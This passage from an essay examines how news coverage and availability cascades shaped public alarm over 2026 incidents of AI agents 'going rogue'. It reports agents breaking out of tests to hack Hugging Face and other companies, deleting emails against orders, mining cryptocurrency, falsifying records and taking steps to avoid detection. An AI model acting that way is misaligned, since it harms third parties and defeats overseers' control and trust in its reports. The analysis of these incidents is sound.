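Journalists can also borrow a template from another country. Pereira Rosa (2018), in *How a small-scale panic turns into an unstoppable news wave*, describes how Portuguese media presented a 2005 beach incident as an *arrastão*, a kind of mass mugging known from Brazil. He suggests that newsrooms tend to dismiss any arguments against a news wave while it is under way.

### July 2026 as a key event

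Journalists soon treated the attack on Hugging Face as the start of a larger story. *Rogue AI aren’t science fiction anymore*, in The Verge's newsletter The Stepback, begins its account with "It all started in July". *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face* (Ortutay, 2026), from the Associated Press, also starts with the attack.

*Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026) had already joined three events under this theme in March, all from within a few weeks. An agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code, another deleted a Meta safety director's emails despite her orders to stop, and the Chinese agent ROME mined cryptocurrency. "One incident is a curiosity", wrote Krueger, a machine learning researcher who founded the campaign group Evitable. "Three in three weeks is a pattern." Fishman's television reporter had also started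 with three events, but Krueger was open about his purpose, which was to argue for a worldwide shutdown of advanced AI development.

After July, journalists who had previously avoided the theme began writing about it. *When AI goes rogue* (2026), published in The Star, is the clearest evidence. It reprints a New York Times article from early August. In May its author had met Nate Soares, who runs a non-profit concerned with the long-term dangers of superintelligence and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares was baffled that more journalists were not writing about the threat to human survival. The author did not write about it then because doing so seemed "at best, premature, and, at worst, like scaremongering", and published a first article on the subject only after the break-ins.

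Here the journalist describes lowering their own threshold for coverage. The article's stated reason is that AI models had gone rogue "in ways they couldn't have only six months ago". The journalist may have been responding to this new evidence or following other reporters. The timing doesn't show which, because they would have started writing in the same week either way.

Journalists also began treating less serious incidents as notable. Ortutay's timeline includes attempts by AI agents to get into the website of Library and Archives Canada. Transluce, the research lab that found them, called them "apparently failed rudimentary hacking attempts" and did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI. Another entry includes OpenAI's discovery that its agents had accessed publicly available information on US government websites in unexpected ways. Before July, neither would have been an obvious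 choice for an international news agency's list of notable events. But Australia's prime minister personally announced an OpenAI agent's intrusion into a health statistics portal, and that would probably have been news at any time.

As Kepplinger and Habermeier's work would predict, some of the cases reported as new had happened earlier. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) quotes a New York Times report from September that OpenAI's agent "went rogue this year in at least four additional incidents". Ortutay's timeline is ordered by disclosure date, so several entries from August onwards concern earlier events. The Gemini break-ins, the Canadian attempts and the Australian intrusion all took place in May or June, before the attack on Hugging Face. The timeline shows companies, governments and researchers reporting more and more about the spring and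 summer, but a reader who mistook the disclosure dates for the dates of the incidents would think AI agents were running wild more and more often through the autumn.

### A label and a list

"Rogue" became the lasting label, and some headlines attributed it to OpenAI. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, a report for the German broadcaster DW, quotes the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called the event "a significant security incident". Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* presented the label as an admission by the company. OpenAI wrote in August that its models had "circumvented controls" and taken actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". That is a serious admission, and for some readers "went rogue" is a fair summary of it. But attributing the phrase to the company makes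 an interpretation look like an agreed fact.

The label then spread to cases it fitted less well. In Ortutay's timeline, the paragraph under the heading "Meta's Muse goes rogue" includes Meta's explanation that its contractor had misconfigured something. Ortutay does note near the top of the article that critics attribute many of these events to the companies' security lapses, but someone who skims the headings would miss that.

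Lists and timelines help keep a theme going because newspapers can reuse them the next day and add new incidents. A version of Ortutay's timeline was already in print on 30 September, and the 10 October version had a new entry for the false police tip. Hackmageddon, a security website, offers *Rogue AI Agents* (2026), a live dashboard that updates automatically as events are added. TechCrunch presented *Here’s all the times AI has gone rogue and hacked other companies* as a complete list, but nobody outside the companies could have guaranteed that it was.

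A list's omissions matter as much as its entries. Ortutay's timeline includes a false tip that a spam filter caught, but omits the British government test in which an agent used invented identities to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code. The test is more worrying by most standards. Her list was only a selection of "notable events", and it reflects what had made news in the United States.

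Some lists have stricter rules. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) scores every case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and for deception, meaning the steps it took to avoid detection. In 25 of the cases, the agent did both to some degree. In five, it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review, but no agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence in its logs. Readers can use the scores to see how bad the cases were and what they had in common, which a list of dates and headlines wouldn't show.

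Automated lists can misstate what incidents have in common. The machine-written summary in the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) states that models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all escaped from controlled environments and attacked outside platforms, "notably Hugging Face". Only OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The test machines for Meta's and Anthropic's models were online by mistake, so those models did not have to escape.

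Covering separate events together can also show readers a connection they might miss in separate stories. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) covered Meta's and Anthropic's cases together and reported that the same contractor, Irregular, had made the same mistake in both.

### Who says what it all means

Journalists who list separate events usually ask an expert to explain what they have in common. In the New York Times article, that expert is Soares, who called the attack on Hugging Face "GPT's first felony" and described a path from agents that grab internet access to agents that grab energy, computing power or human helpers. "We're not there yet, but that's the trajectory we're on", he said. The article reports that the hacks themselves were relatively harmless, so nearly all of its alarm comes from this extrapolation. It also mentions Anthropic's three break-ins but omits the misconfiguration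 behind them, which makes the trajectory look smoother than it was.

Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), published two days after OpenAI's announcement, presented one event as a general ability in its headline. It quoted Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team that tests models for dangerous abilities, telling his staff to remember the moment as a first in AI safety. Graham knew the subject well, but he also worked for OpenAI's main competitor.

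Journalists sometimes supply the theme themselves. *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (Bensinger and Seetharaman, 2026), a Reuters article from September, presented developments at several AI companies as "a series of cascading events" in which the companies' creations "threatened to break humanity itself". "Cascading" suggests that each event set off the next, but events that happen within the same ten days may be unrelated.

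Experts can weaken a theme as well as strengthen it. Charlotte Wien compared five Danish news waves about care for the elderly and found, in Vasterman's summary, that sources and experts tended to deflate a wave by explaining how complicated the matter was. Some experts tried this in 2026. One told Live Science, for *Why is AI going on a hacking spree?*, that the threat was "human malice, supercharged by AI scale and speed", not AI that decides to go rogue.

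Journalists use the attack on Hugging Face to introduce later cases, and they have simplified it in the process. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* says that the agents thought Hugging Face would have the solution to their test. That was OpenAI's first explanation, but METR's investigators found that the agents were mainly looking for clues to the scoring. The attack does not quite fit Kitzinger's definition of a template, because a template has a settled meaning and people were still arguing about what the attack meant months later. The film *The Terminator* fits better, even though it is fiction. An Associated Press report on the attack joked that the film's director, James Cameron, "did warn us", and Krueger had already written of a "Terminator-style scenario" in March.

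### The dispute over "rogue"

The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport makes the fullest objection to the word "rogue" in *Did OpenAI's new model go rogue?* He explains that a language model only produces text, while a separate program, called a harness, prompts the model for a plan and then carries out the steps. OpenAI had connected a model to hacking tools and given it a hacking test. Such a system is designed to get round restrictions and break into servers, so in Newport's view the incident revealed no surprising new capability. Nor did he see the odd target as a sign of a rogue intelligence, since the makers of the test had often seen agents succeed by a route other than the one supplied. Newport blamed OpenAI, citing a Financial Times report that the company had been warned of a "breakaway hacking incident" and that its staff were unsurprised when one happened.

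Newport makes the point again in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, where he imagines strapping a weedwhacker to a dog to clear an overgrown yard. If the dog jumped the fence and damaged the neighbours' cars, people would blame the owner rather than lament that the dog had "gone rogue".

Later evidence supports what Newport said about the company but weakens his account of the agents. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not applied its usual protections. However, in an investigation published about a month after Newport's first essay, METR found that some agents had called the attack unethical and left, while others had falsified records. Calling the agents "unpredictable" leaves out much of this behavior. The comparison with the dog is also weaker than it seems, because a dog with a negligent owner can still do something that nobody asked it to do.

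Nathan Hamiel, a cybersecurity expert, suspects a commercial motive. In *Uh oh! AI agents broke free and went on a hacking spree*, he told Science News Explores that a company whose agents escape can draw attention to how powerful its model is. That is a good reason to be wary of how companies describe these events, but not much reason to doubt that they happened, because Hugging Face detected and announced the intrusion before OpenAI came forward.

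The main reply to the critics is that the word describes something the cases share. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, examined incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. In each, a model working with some independence broke through its intended boundaries and acted against real systems, and "no one had specifically authorized those actions". This definition requires neither malice nor consciousness. A comment beneath Newport's first essay similarly argued that an AI system that pursues a narrow goal very competently can do great damage without ill will.

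Much of the disagreement arises because "rogue" can mean either that a system did what nobody had authorised or that it has an agenda of its own. Ortutay's introduction moves from the first meaning to the second when it mentions fears that bots could "break away and work toward their own agenda". The first meaning fits the attack on Hugging Face very well, but it fits Meta's case only loosely. According to the Inquirer, Meta had told its model to hack a fictitious company, and the model broke into a real one whose website used the same name. No one had authorised an attack on the real company, but the model was trying to follow its instructions. The best evidence for the second meaning is that some of OpenAI's agents dropped their own tasks to gather access for the group, though even they were still working on a problem that had grown out of the test.

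The programmer Simon Willison (2026) files these events on his blog under "accidental cyberattacks". "Accidental" accurately describes the companies' part, since none of them meant to attack anyone, but it fits poorly when an agent recognises its target as a real company and continues.

### Was AI coverage already alarmist?

Studies of AI news coverage before 2026 mostly contradict a long-standing complaint from some people in the technology industry that journalists are obsessed with killer robots. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, cites British research from 2018 in which nearly 60% of news articles about AI centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements. A review of 30 published studies found that most reported largely positive evaluations of AI. Nielsen notes exceptions, including journalism that puts possible extinction ahead of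 present harms, which the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt criticises as "AI panic".

More recent work has found caution, at least in prominent newspapers. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) had three trained coders classify 208 articles about AI from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. The articles tended to focus more on everyday uses and current effects than on speculative futures. Their tone was more positive when only an AI tool's developers or sellers discussed it. The study uses "hype" to mean excessive enthusiasm, so it is a better test of whether newspapers oversold AI than of whether they exaggerated its dangers. Its articles date from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT's release and four years before the attack on Hugging Face.

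João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied one newspaper each from the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil over a longer period, from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found less hype than critics suppose and more "drama", in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over a technology whose arrival seems unavoidable but whose course is uncertain. Magalhães thinks this coverage served the interests of large technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who want to resist AI. All three newspapers commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Readers of the August 2026 New York Times article, which used Cold War arms control as a model for slowing AI down, had probably seen AI compared to nuclear weapons several years earlier.

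## How does a belief about danger spread by being repeated?

Newsrooms that copy one another can produce a wave of coverage, but that coverage creates a shared belief only if readers also influence one another. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explained how that can happen. They started from the fact that few people can check a danger such as a chemical spill for themselves. In their theory, an availability cascade is a self-reinforcing process in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep repeating it in public.

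The spread of a belief about danger through repetition combines two simpler processes. In an informational cascade, people adopt a belief because others seem to hold it. In a reputational cascade, people profess a belief because they want approval or fear blame.

### Learning from other people's alarm

Joining an informational cascade can be rational. Kuran and Sunstein describe the process in words, drawing on mathematical models that economists developed in the early 1990s. A small numerical example shows how reasonable people can all end up wrong.

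Suppose an old waste dump is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Each resident privately finds one clue, such as a smell in the basement or a doctor's remark, and such clues are right 70% of the time. The residents then give their opinions one after another. Each hears the earlier opinions but not the clues behind them, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced goes by their own clue.

An alarming clue turns up 70% of the time if the dump is dangerous and 30% of the time if it is safe, so it multiplies the odds of danger by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. A reassuring clue divides the odds by the same factor.

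| Resident | Private clue | Odds of danger from earlier opinions | Odds after adding own clue | Stated opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Alarming | 1 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 | Dangerous |
| Second | Alarming | 2.3 to 1 | 5.4 to 1 | Dangerous |
| Third | Reassuring | 5.4 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 | Dangerous |
| Fourth | Reassuring | 5.4 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 | Dangerous |

The third resident's own clue suggests that the dump is safe, but two people have already called it dangerous, so it is reasonable for her to say the same. Her opinion and all later ones add no information. The fourth resident can work out that she would have said "dangerous" whatever her clue was, so he has only the first two opinions and his own clue to go on, as she did. The same is true of everyone after him. Even if a thousand residents agree, the odds that the dump is dangerous are still only 5.4 to 1.

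If the dump is really safe, the first two clues will both be false alarms 9% of the time and both be right 49% of the time. Otherwise the first two residents disagree, the odds return to even, and the next two start over. In the long run, about 16% of such communities settle on a false alarm, because most residents' clues stay private. If 101 residents instead voted without hearing one another, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 votes.

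A consensus like this is fragile because it is based on two clues. A public soil test as informative as two reassuring clues would bring the odds back to even, however many people had joined the consensus. Kuran and Sunstein note that a small shock can overturn a judgement based on so little evidence.

Real people probably don't discount later opinions as carefully as these residents do. Someone who mistook ten echoed opinions for ten independent clues would put the odds of danger at about 4,800 to 1. The availability heuristic also raises people's estimates of the danger, because each repetition makes it easier to bring to mind. Kuran and Sunstein cite experiments in which repeating a statement made it more believable, even when nobody new had endorsed it.

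### Saying what others expect

People also misreport what they think. In 1996 TWA Flight 800 crashed, killing all 230 people on board, and rumours of terrorism spread. As of 1999, none of the evidence pointed to a bomb or a missile. According to Kuran and Sunstein, there were signs that officials only pretended to take the rumours seriously, because a denial would have seemed callous. A White House commission proposed extensive new security measures within 45 days, and President Clinton soon approved most of them, at an estimated direct cost to taxpayers of $400 million a year.

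Such insincerity misleads people who are trying to learn. In the example of the dump, suppose the second resident's clue was reassuring, but he called the dump dangerous to avoid seeming heartless. Anyone who took him at his word would put the odds at 5.4 to 1, when they are actually even because the first two clues cancel out.

Social pressure also removes doubts from public discussion. When some critics fall silent, those who remain meet fewer people who agree with them and have to justify themselves at greater length, so more of them give up. Kuran and Sunstein call this an "unavailability cascade". They also cite Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people often gave a plainly wrong answer about the length of a line after everyone else in the room had given it. The others were secretly working for Asch. When just one of them disagreed with the rest, far fewer people gave the wrong answer,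 so even one open dissenter can make a difference.

Kuran and Sunstein would call a public scare a cascade only if some people's alarm caused other people's alarm. They would not use the term if millions of people watched news of a plane crash and each decided independently that flying is dangerous.

Cascades can start by accident, but availability entrepreneurs try to start them on purpose by publicising selected events and interpreting them for the public. They may work for governments, companies, news organisations or charities, or independently, as the best-known one in Kuran and Sunstein's article did. Their motives may be selfish or altruistic. Most of them probably believe what they say, since they rely on the availability heuristic like everyone else and often have friends who share their fears. They also need a receptive audience. In the United States of the 1990s, a campaign against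 nuclear power was much more likely to succeed than one against candles at the dinner table.

### Love Canal

Between 1942 and 1953, the Hooker Chemical Company dumped more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste in Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. It covered the waste with dirt and sold the site to the local school board for $1. The area became a neighbourhood of more than 200 houses, with a school and a playground on the old canal. After several unusually wet years, the canal overflowed in 1976, and local newspapers began to report residents' fears about burns, foul smells and black sludge. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in basements near the dump. In early 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency confirmed the finding but reported that the water was safe to drink.

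That June, the newspaper stories alarmed Lois Gibbs, a housewife who lived nearby. She went door to door with a petition, became president of the homeowners' association, and urged residents to report every suspected symptom, even a couple of extra pimples. The local health department tried to calm people with results from controlled studies but did not explain what the numbers meant. One woman with three sick children looked at the sheet of figures and began to cry.

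In August the state health commissioner declared an emergency, called the site a "great and imminent peril", and sought to move pregnant women and children under two. Gibbs demanded to know what the dump would do to everybody else. The governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to relocate 239 families. In 1980 a government-commissioned study reported chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents, and someone leaked it to the press before other scientists had reviewed it. Residents then took two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families. Meanwhile, a panel of experts had endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but this had little influence. The publicity also helped pass the Superfund law on abandoned waste sites, though the EPA had begun drafting it before the scare.

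Scientists later discredited the chromosome study. Follow-up research by the state health department found no abnormal health trends among the residents, and in 1982 an EPA study of 6,000 soil, air and groundwater samples found "no evidence of environmental contamination". Kuran and Sunstein concluded that nobody had proved the dump was ever a significant risk to anyone.

Their conclusion calls for some caution, because they took several of these findings from secondary sources, including a review of "unfounded health scares", and because a few hundred families are too few to rule out a modest increase in a rare disease. The residents also had more to go on than their neighbours' beliefs. The state's most senior health official told them they were in danger, and studies that looked sound at the time seemed to confirm it. Wanting to leave was reasonable given the information they had in 1979.

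### Alar

Apple growers used to spray their trees with Alar, a chemical that kept the fruit on the branch longer. About 1% of it was UDMH, a carcinogen. In January 1989 Alar's manufacturer, Uniroyal, was halfway through a two-year safety study. Rats and mice exposed to moderate amounts of Alar had developed no more tumours than usual, but those exposed to high levels of UDMH had developed more. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, used these preliminary results to calculate that Alar would give cancer to about one in 4,200 preschool children exposed to it.

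The television programme *60 Minutes* used a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones as the backdrop for the claim that Alar was dangerous. The NRDC had planned, in effect, to start a cascade by repeating its message so often, through so many outlets, that ordinary consumers could not avoid it and the story would "achieve a life of its own". Schools stopped serving apples, and one caller asked whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump. Growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months. The EPA put the risk at one in 111,000, but demand for apples had already collapsed, and Uniroyal agreed to stop selling Alar in the United States before the end of the year.

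The EPA later lowered its estimate to one in 250,000, about a sixtieth of the NRDC's figure, and a United Nations panel concluded that Alar was not dangerous to people. But in 1998 two scientists, David Rall and Philip Landrigan, wrote in the *Washington Post* that the campaign had been based on "solid science". The growers' lawsuit against the broadcaster failed because the judge concluded that they could not prove its statements were false. The NRDC seems to have greatly overestimated the risk, though the EPA never put it at zero.

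Kuran and Sunstein open with three vivid cases, joking that this exploits their readers' own reliance on the availability heuristic, and admit that they chose the cases because the data illustrate the theory nicely. Cases chosen for that reason can show that harmful cascades happen and what harm they do, but not how common they are, so the claim that cascades are "perhaps the leading" source of risk-related scares remains unproven. The evidence that people hid their doubts is also mostly narrative. Anonymous surveys from the time would have shown how many people at Love Canal privately disagreed with what they said in public.

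### Useful alarms and false reassurance

A cascade can spread a true belief as easily as a false one. In the early 1970s few Americans thought second-hand smoke was harmful, and anyone who asked a smoker to move risked an angry reply. By 1999 most thought it was harmful, and smokers risked disapproval instead. Kuran and Sunstein believe that many people had come to exaggerate this risk, but they count campaigns like the one against second-hand smoke among the ways to break a harmful silence. If everyone who talks about a serious problem looks like a fanatic, people who privately agree will keep quiet, and a skilled campaigner may be the only person who can get them to speak up.

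Reassurance can cascade too. If the first two residents in the example had found reassuring clues, the third would have called the dump safe despite an alarming clue of her own. When the dump is dangerous, about 16% of communities will wrongly settle on "safe". Kuran and Sunstein describe how a prominent columnist who dismisses a danger could produce the same result if people who depend on the columnist's goodwill are afraid to voice their worries.

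Neglect attracts less attention than panic, but it can be just as harmful. *The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2001) describes a late-1980s EPA project that compared the public's ranking of environmental health risks with that of the agency's own experts. The public's top five included radioactive waste and hazardous waste sites, neither of which the experts rated "high". The public ranked indoor air pollution and radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, at the bottom, though the experts rated both "high". The comparison doesn't prove that a cascade caused the neglect, since people may never have heard much about radon.

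### Slowing a cascade down

Most of Kuran and Sunstein's remedies would give governments time and information before they respond to public demands. Independent experts would review the evidence behind new regulations, anonymously if necessary, because scientists can also be afraid to contradict a popular belief. Agencies would have to compare costs with benefits. In the TWA case, this might have shown that extra airport security made flying more expensive and pushed some travellers into driving, which is more dangerous. A congressional committee would rank risks against one another, a White House office would gain power over priorities, and courts could strike down rules that plainly did more harm than good.

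They proposed a public website that would list the estimated probability of each danger, first in simple terms and then in more detail for those who wanted it. The site would present both sides of scientific disputes. It would also compare anonymous polls with polls in which people had to answer openly, since a gap between the two would reveal hidden doubts.

Kuran and Sunstein's most controversial suggestion concerns laws against false statements about products. Twelve American states had such laws for food, and Texas cattle producers had unsuccessfully sued the talk-show host Oprah Winfrey under one. Kuran and Sunstein thought these laws could discourage deliberate scares if they covered only statements the speaker knew to be false. They conceded that the threat of a lawsuit might also silence people who knew of real hazards, which seems a serious drawback when a product's maker holds most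 of the evidence about it.

The other measures also have a drawback, since anything that slows hasty regulation also slows the response to a real emergency. Kuran and Sunstein tried to allow for this by asking the same institutions to look for serious risks that the public was ignoring. They also admitted that in the Alar case the official findings might have come too late to help the growers.

### Mistakes or values?

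Sunstein later developed these ideas in a book, *Laws of Fear*, which recommended leaving more decisions about risk to experts insulated from politics. In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) objected that he had overlooked "cultural cognition", people's tendency to form beliefs about risk that reflect and reinforce their view of how society should work. If public fears express values, they argued, then handing decisions to experts not only corrects mistakes but also cuts the law off from ordinary people's ideas of a good society.

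Dan Kahan later summarised the dispute in a talk, *Is cultural cognition an instance of "bounded rationality"?* His group argued that a theory in which the public makes mistakes and experts correct them cannot explain the conflicts over climate change, gun control and nuclear power, which are mainly between different sections of the public. Its other argument, about democracy, was that experts have no obvious claim to know better when a disagreement comes from rival values.

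Sunstein replied that when cultural cognition leads people to conclusions about facts, it is mostly another product of limited reasoning. He wrote that officials should respect people's values, but that "it is hardly undemocratic for them to ignore people's errors of fact." In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) answered that worldviews affect experts' judgements too, and that a real commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing the public's perceptions as defects of reasoning.

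Kahan's group spent the next decade testing Sunstein's reply. In several studies, the people most inclined to reason carefully were the most divided on subjects including climate change, fracking and concealed handguns. If cultural cognition came from lazy thinking, these people should have agreed more with one another. In experiments, they used their reasoning skill to find evidence for their own side and explain away the rest.

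These results are strong evidence that careless thinking is not to blame, but they do not show that either side's factual beliefs are correct. Kahan wrote that a society in which everyone reasons this way will be slow to agree on the dangers it really faces.

The two camps were closer than their titles suggest. Kuran and Sunstein had accepted in 1999 that people may reasonably object more to some risks than to others that kill just as many, and that separate communities can have separate cascades. Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What?*, also acknowledged that a person's cultural predispositions partly determine which examples come to mind. The two camps still disagreed about who should decide when facts and values are hard to separate. AI break-ins raise factual questions, such as how often an agent gets out of a test, and also questions of value that better statistics will not settle,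 such as whether a company may impose even a small risk on strangers who never agreed to it.

### Entrepreneurs in the AI debate

Krueger, who was calling three AI incidents a pattern as early as March 2026, closely fits the definition of an availability entrepreneur. In his Fortune commentary (2026), he selects events, interprets them as warning signs, and proposes controlling or eliminating the advanced chips that power AI development. He also tells readers that they need to demand action from AI companies and their government. The term is not an insult, and it applies whether or not he is right. Gibbs was also an availability entrepreneur, as were the people who campaigned against second-hand smoke.

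The theory's best-known admirer is Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests heavily in AI and who in 2023 dismissed fears about the technology as a moral panic. In his post *Availability Cascades*, he calls the theory the most important idea he has come across in twenty years. The post doesn't mention AI, but someone could easily use the theory to dismiss public alarm about AI as mere contagion.

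The theory does not support that use. In his own summary, Andreessen writes that nobody can judge a topic's importance by whether it has set off a cascade or how large the cascade is. A popular fear may therefore be well founded, as widespread calm may be a mistake. He also counts startup founders as availability entrepreneurs, because they try to start a cascade about their products. On that view, an AI company that publicises its model's achievements is doing much the same as a campaigner who publicises the model's break-ins.

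Elsewhere he applies the idea so broadly that it explains very little. His examples include communism, individualism, elections and fashions. He treats the subject of a cascade as more or less arbitrary, whereas Kuran and Sunstein held that cascades need a receptive public and do not appear at random. If nearly every shared belief comes from a cascade, then attributing the fear of AI to one does not help us judge whether the fear is justified.

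### Was September 2026 a cascade?

Some features of the alarm fit the theory well. The attack on Hugging Face was a striking trigger, and most people who read about it could not examine the models themselves. They depended on journalists, who were also following one another. The New York Times writer admitted that an article about human extinction had seemed like scaremongering in May, which hints at reputational pressure. By August the subject had become respectable. If many other journalists had been holding back for the same reason, the months before July look like a small cascade of silence that ended with the attack.

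The cascade explanation fits the September warnings from inside Anthropic less well. Kuran and Sunstein noted that people with considerable private information may remain unmoved by a cascade, and both Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger had worked where they could see things that the public could not. In the example of the dump, suppose that public opinion already implies odds of 5.4 to 1 that there is a danger, and that an insider's information is right 90% of the time. Reassuring information would lower the odds to about 0.6 to 1, so an honest insider who had it would contradict everybody else. An insider who raises the alarm therefore gives the public new information, which raises the odds to about 49 to 1.

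That calculation makes two assumptions that favor the insiders. The first is that their information is independent, but people who work together on AI safety read the same papers and talk to one another, so they may be in their own local cascade. The second is that they have inside information about the question at issue. Coxon could observe how Anthropic behaved, and Hubinger could study its current models, but most of their warnings about extinction concerned the systems of the next decade, to which neither had privileged access.

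In a pure cascade, people add endorsements without adding evidence. That also fits this case poorly, because between July and October 2026 companies and investigators kept disclosing break-ins that the public had not known about, often to the companies' embarrassment. A reader who grew more worried with each disclosure may simply have been learning. Public dissent also continued. Critics such as Cal Newport kept objecting to the word "rogue", whereas at Love Canal people who questioned the danger risked being called accomplices in a cover-up.

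To tell a cascade from ordinary learning, researchers would need to know what made people change their minds. They could compare weeks that brought new facts with weeks in which the media mostly repeated old ones. If worry rose just as fast in both, repetition probably caused much of the increase. They could also trace a sample of statements of alarm to their sources, to see whether a hundred articles rested on dozens of separate findings or on two or three.

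Researchers could also compare security engineers, who can read a technical report and should react mainly to what is in it, with people who lack that knowledge and have to rely on the apparent consensus. A large rise in worry among the second group, with little change in the first, would point to a cascade. Researchers could find out whether people are more or less worried than they admit in company by asking comparable groups the same questions, anonymously and in front of others.

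Reassuring news is perhaps the best test of whether people are learning from evidence, because they should then respond to good news as well as bad. For example, Anthropic's wider search of its records found no further case as severe as the four break-ins. People who trusted the search and were weighing the evidence should have become a little less worried about undiscovered break-ins, even if the four known cases still troubled them. In a cascade, most people would never have heard about the search result.

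## Why do some incidents cause more alarm than their harm explains, and others less?

A cascade explains how alarm spreads once people begin repeating it, but not why only some incidents start one. Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip to the Philadelphia police did no known damage, yet it made national news. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) examines why events that experts consider minor can cause great concern and expense, while some well-documented deadly hazards get little public attention. It proposes a framework for tracing risk amplification and attenuation, the social processes that make concern about a risk larger or smaller than its direct harm would suggest.

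### From an accident to its ripples

The framework follows a hazard from an event to the way people portray it, the people and institutions that pass the message on, the public's response, and the further effects of that response. The best-known example is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Kasperson and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone would die from the radioactivity it released.

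Whether or not information about an event is accurate, its volume, the extent of disagreement among experts, its drama, and the associations of its wording can all increase concern. Even balanced coverage may alarm people if there is enough of it, because it reminds them of earlier accidents and failures. The physicist Alvin Weinberg remarked that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them. An example of dramatic information is a report during the Three Mile Island accident that warned a hydrogen bubble could blow the head off the reactor within two days.

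The message then passes through what the framework calls amplification stations, which include the scientists who assess a risk, government agencies, journalists, campaigners, friends and colleagues. Each station drops some of the information, interprets the rest and sends out a new version. Amplification can happen without journalists. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain, and the retelling made the risk sound greater.

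The public's response has secondary effects, such as lost trust, lower sales, liability costs and stricter regulation. The Three Mile Island accident devastated the company that owned the plant, reduced reactor operation worldwide and strengthened opposition to nuclear power. Kasperson and colleagues compared these effects to ripples in a pond, since they can reach people who had nothing to do with the event. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French producers celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, then fell by more than 25%.

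Some reactions to an incident change the danger itself. After Three Mile Island, operators shut down and restarted nuclear plants more often for safety checks, although these are by far the riskiest stages of operation. Other reactions lead to new events. The attack on Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its old tests, and the break-ins it found set off further reactions.

### Dread, unfamiliarity and signal value

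Much of the framework's account of public response came from the work of Paul Slovic, a psychologist who co-authored it. In the 1970s, he and his colleagues asked students, members of the League of Women Voters, members of a service club and a group of experts to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. Participants gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion. *Rating the Risks* reports that the students and the League members ranked nuclear power first, and the club members ranked it eighth. The experts ranked it 20th, behind swimming, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994).

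The researchers found estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' ratings followed these estimates so closely that the experts seem to have treated risk and yearly deaths as the same thing. The other groups' ratings followed the estimates only moderately, and depended more on how much people dreaded a hazard, how likely they thought a mishap was to be fatal, and how many deaths they expected in a normal year and in a disastrous one. Together, these factors predicted the students' and League members' ratings almost perfectly.

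People rated nuclear power at or near the extreme on every undesirable characteristic. They saw its risks as involuntary, uncontrollable, unfamiliar and catastrophic. More than a quarter of them expected at least 100,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous. The Reactor Safety Study, an official assessment, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, and put the odds against it happening in the coming year at about two million to one. The gap may be smaller than those figures suggest, because the 3,300 excludes later deaths from cancer.

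Slovic's group reduced the characteristics to two dimensions, which he later called dread and unknown risk. AI was not among the 30 items, but an AI agent that breaks into other organisations' systems would probably rate high on both. Its victims did not agree to the risk, and its developers may struggle to explain what it did.

People also tend to think an event reveals more when it involves something unfamiliar. Kasperson and colleagues pointed out that a train wreck can kill many people and cause little public concern, because people believe they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor may cause far more concern if people take it as a sign that nobody understands or controls the technology. An event's signal value is how much it seems to reveal about future or hidden danger, apart from the harm it did. Slides from Decision Research, the institute Slovic led, give the Bhopal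 chemical leak, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as examples of high-signal events.

An event can have high signal value without causing any direct harm. One example from Kasperson and colleagues is an official's resignation "in conscience", which may lead people to conclude that managers are concealing a risk. People could draw the same conclusion from Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic. Reassurance can also backfire. When regulators announce that a contaminant poses very little risk compared with other things, people may conclude that the regulators don't care who gets hurt. An AI company that calls a break-in a mere misconfiguration runs a similar risk.

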